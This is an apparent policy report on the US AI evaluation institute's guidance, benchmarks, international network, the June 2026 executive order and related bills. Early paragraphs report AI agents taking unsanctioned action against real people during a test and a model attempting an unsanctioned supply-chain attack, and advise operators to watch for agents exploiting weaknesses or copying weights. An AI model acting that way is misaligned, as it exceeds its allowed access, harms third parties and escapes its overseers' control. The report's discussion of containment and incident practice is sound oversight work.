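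The advice on technical controls is that operators should give an agent only the access it needs, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and watch for ways it could copy model weights. They should assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the system around them. Organisations should also record near-misses, which are events that did not become incidents but foreseeably could have.

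In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that, during a routine cyber test, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software or services that others depend on). UK AISI has more staff and money than the American institute, yet it failed to contain agents during its own tests. This is a strong reason to apply the practices to evaluators as well as developers.

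The work on incidents came from the AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to existing standards and plans for responding to incidents (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). Raunak and Cihon presented these slides at a NIST workshop in May that drew more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating the agency's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents among the next steps. Many organisations already use NIST's cybersecurity guidance, so the update could reach more of them than a separate document for AI companies would.

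The industrial security company Nozomi Networks responded to the October practices with *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT*, which explains how asset inventories and anomaly detection fit the practices. This is marketing from a company that sells such tools, so it is only weak evidence of adoption. A developer changing its shutdown procedures or reporting an incident to the government under practice nine would be much better evidence.

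NIST's cybersecurity programme also publishes AI guidance, separately from the institute. In November 2026 it released a draft that classifies attacks on machine-learning systems and ways to reduce the damage, and NIST will take comments on the draft until December 18 (NIST, 2026). NIST would probably have kept writing about AI security without the institute, though perhaps with less access to frontier developers.

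### Research with outsiders

The November draft, SP 2400-801, is about measuring uplift, which benchmarks do poorly. A typical study compares people who do a task using a model to similar people who do it without one. Such studies are difficult because the model may be out of date before the study ends, and people in the comparison group may already use other AI tools. The institute opened a 90-day comment period with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), so there is no final version to adopt yet.

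DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the institute developed with Scale AI, is a cheaper but less direct measure. It has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, which have both harmless and harmful uses. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. The models typically got about 50% of the questions right, and the best got about 67%.

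The results on safeguards are more worrying. Even when models recognised a question as potentially dual-use, they usually answered it. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models' ratings of how severe the questions were also differed a lot from experts' ratings. These results suggest the models have trouble weighing risks against benefits. Measuring how much a novice could achieve with the answers would require a separate study with people.

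DualChem is good evidence that the institute shaped an outside project. FedScoop quotes Scale's head of policy as saying the government chose the subject. Scale provided the capacity to build the test and has kept the data private. But the benchmark appeared 20 months after the two sides announced their agreement, and the published results are Scale's own. Scale also sells testing services to governments, so its enthusiasm for building more benchmarks is partly commercial.

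An agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to study private data without exposing it, addresses a related problem. Researchers need access to models and data to check a finding, but developers want to protect both. NIST (2026) said in March that the work would inform voluntary standards for measuring AI's effects, including on productivity. If the approach works, outsiders could check results they now have to take on trust, but this was still only a plan when the agreement began.

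The aims of two broader projects are so far clearer than their results. The AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in early 2026, is meant to help agents act securely for their users and work with other systems. The second project is the institute's consortium of outside organisations, which was renamed in May 2026. NIST said the consortium would focus on AI innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation. Its most visible contribution is to the report AI 800-4, which drew on three workshops, including one consortium event.

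### A network that dropped "safety"

The institute's international work began in April 2024, when the United States and the United Kingdom agreed to test models together and share research, model access and staff. That November, the Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

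American priorities changed within three months. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint declaration. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The network continued, and in July UK AISI reported on a joint exercise in which countries tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information.

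By the end of 2025, the international network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, presents the change as a commitment to rigorous, evidence-based work. The new name also dropped the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already removed from their own names. Politics probably played a part, but the name does describe what the members still do together, since governments can agree on how to run a test even when they disagree about regulation.

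In February 2026, the network published practices and open questions for automated evaluations. They cover many of the same topics as AI 800-2, an American draft published about two weeks earlier. The draft may have influenced the international text, or both may have come from the same discussions between institutes. Either way, the network gives the institute a way to reach evaluators abroad that it would not have by publishing alone.

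Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue this work. Britain seems to have taken on much of the coordination by then. UK AISI published accounts of both the February practices and the Seoul meeting, while NIST's list of news about the institute includes only the first. NIST credits the institute with founding the network, and Beaumont says Britain helped launch it.

Britain has also built ties that do not depend on Washington, including an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. According to Beaumont, governments, companies and academics around the world use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. The American institute did a lot to bring the network together, but the other countries would probably now keep cooperating on tests if it left.

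## Influence on federal and state AI policy

President Biden gave the US AI Safety Institute its first major role in national security policy in an October 2024 memorandum. He made it the government's main contact with developers for voluntary testing and directed it to seek early tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. The institute had already signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and by December it had tested a model from each, so the memorandum mostly formalized work that was under way.

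The memorandum also assigned testing for nuclear and radiological risks to the Energy Department and directed the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop classified tests of how much models could help with cyberattacks. The NSA therefore had a role in testing models well before the Trump administration put it in charge of deciding which models need special handling.

### The Action Plan and federal purchasing

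The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* names CAISI in about a dozen recommended actions. NIST counts seventeen, but that may include some given to NIST as a whole. CAISI leads national security tests of American and rival countries' models. In other actions it only supports another agency, as in a military research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems.

The plan visibly affected the institute's work, particularly on Chinese models and AI incidents. But one task seems to have lapsed. CAISI was to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves officials free to stop publishing them. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such findings.

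The institute's agreement with the General Services Administration on evaluating models for federal purchase could give developers a stronger reason to care about its tests. They can ignore voluntary guidance, but a test that affects whether the government buys their products could affect their sales. So far, no published purchasing decision appears to be based on the institute's results.

### The executive order of June 2026

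The order followed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model that could find large numbers of unknown flaws in widely used software. Trump rejected a first version hours before a planned signing in May and signed a revised one on June 2. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up a process with four parts:

1. **Benchmark:** the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold. They consult White House officials and the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST.
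2. **Designation:** the NSA director decides whether a model passes the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model".
3. **Access:** the developer can give the government the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. **Partners:** the government and the developer choose the partners who get early access, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The order bars using this process to create a mandatory licence, but developers cannot refuse the designation. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, objected that the NSA decides the designation using a benchmark developers can neither see nor contest.

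Commerce has a say in designing the process, but it is not among the agencies the NSA director must consult about a particular model. It also has no named role in the order's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and the order does not mention CAISI. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes from the May draft: the access period fell from 90 days to 30, and the Commerce Secretary was added to the officials to be consulted on the design.

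### Did the order build on the institute's work or replace it?

The order plausibly built on the institute's work. CAISI's agreements already allowed early access, classified testing and help from other agencies. The institute announced three of these agreements in May, while the administration was considering the order, and the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, called CAISI the "right institutional home" for evaluation, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The order also covers only cyber abilities, leaving the institute's work on biology, chemistry and agent security unchanged.

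Some people thought CAISI's existing arrangements made a new process unnecessary. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in May that developers could agree to show CAISI any model with significantly new abilities a few weeks before release. This would need no new law and would not create a checkpoint that a later administration could use for political ends.

There is stronger evidence that the order moved power elsewhere. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) highlighted that the order gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, and CAISI was to continue testing internally. Gizmodo's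 *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

This is much better evidence of a deliberate restriction than the claims on secondary sites, though CAISI's July reports on Chinese models show that the pause was short or partial. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House in June to let CAISI keep publishing where possible and to have it work alongside the NSA. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

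CAISI's methods and staff probably remained useful to the new process, but the NSA received the authority to decide. Given the 2024 memorandum, the NSA might have led a test even without CAISI. CAISI more likely contributed by showing that developers would voluntarily hand over unreleased models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that because the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's, check the evaluations, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. This would give NIST a useful job but would still leave the institute out of deciding which models meet the standard.

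### What has happened since

The government made its first big decisions about models before the process was ready. When it restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos in June, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the move arbitrary and found no formal test or agreed threshold behind it. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but a later Transformer article judged that its results had little influence. Also in June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wider release in July. The later article found that CAISI was only peripherally involved in these decisions.

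Critics from different political camps concluded that the voluntary system was in practice a form of licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument in June. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) made it in August, pointing out that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. Companies did face real pressure, but it came from export controls and the White House, so it does not show that CAISI's own agreements had become compulsory.

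The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. On August 3, a White House official told Reuters that the team would discuss the tests with companies, but did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Officials were about to brief Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had not yet seen the details. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, and Transformer had heard in July that CAISI would have a "crucial" role. Both reports suggest continuity with existing testing, but they describe expectations from before the framework was in use.

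The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to the institute because it has done much of its best-documented testing jointly with UK AISI. Without the framework's text or any published results, outsiders cannot tell how many models the NSA has designated or whether CAISSI ran any of the tests.

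### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on the companies to check themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves".

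The Accord had no dates until December. By December 31, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

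None of these commitments gives CAISSI a task. The dates came from a meeting with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and one of the two officials to whom senior CAISSI staff would reportedly move, also attended. Auditors could use the institute's guidance on benchmarks and incidents, and a measurement agency would be well suited to setting common standards for them. So far, the companies appear free to set their own standards.

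### Bills to write the institute into law

Congress has been more supportive than the White House. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the institute in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A later administration would then need Congress to abolish it. The bill would also commission a study of whether to move the institute out of NIST and give it more powers, according to Transformer.

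The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Transformer attributes the amount to a House procedural rule that limits what such bills can authorise. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called it "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts the institute could hire. The $100 million would roughly cover the work the Action Plan already asks the institute to do, which the Institute for Progress estimates would cost $84 million a year.

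Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, have sponsored a broader bill on AI standards, evaluation tools and research, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. Its first title covers voluntary standards, testbeds and international cooperation. An earlier version, which would have written the US AI Safety Institute into law, passed the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2024 but was never enacted.

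Neither bill appears to have passed its full chamber by early December. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, when any bill not yet law will lapse. The unanimous committee vote suggests that a simple bill to make the institute permanent could still win support under the new majority. A bill giving it real authority over developers would be harder to pass, and would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

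### What the states took from it

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest AI models to consider applicable guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and NIST, among others. Developers would not have had to follow the guidance, but ignoring it would have been harder to defend. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His veto message cited the institute's work on national security guidance as an example of the evidence-based approach he wanted. At the time, the institute had not finished any guidance on the subject.

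SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, relies much less on the institute. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. The law does not single out the institute's guidance. Its requirements resemble parts of the institute's draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, but this is weak evidence of influence because some developers' own frameworks predate the draft.

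SB 53 allows federal guidance to have legal effect in one way. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. California can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent or stricter, and developers can then comply by following those standards instead. A document from the institute could qualify if it set such standards.

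New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to SB 53 after amendments, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also refers to standards in general. The institute could influence how companies comply with both laws by writing standards they adopt, but neither law depends on the institute.

### The argument over preemption

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. The institute matters to this debate because supporters of preemption need a federal alternative to the state laws they want to remove.

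Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a broader bill that would establish the institute in law, authorise $100 million for it and override many state AI laws. The institute would leave NIST but stay in the Commerce Department, and it would license the private organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

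The best argument for this exchange is that the institute can test models with classified information and draw on specialists from the NSA and the national laboratories. States would struggle to build the same expertise. Companies would also not have to satisfy different rules in each state.

The main problem with preempting state laws in exchange for only voluntary tests is that it would remove enforceable duties without replacing them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties if they do not. The institute currently cannot require any of this. Licensed audits would partly replace these duties, but the institute would need far more staff and money to supervise them. According to Transformer, most Democrats thought the draft's preemption clause was too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in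 the current Congress. Obernolte's narrower bill keeps the part that both parties agree on.
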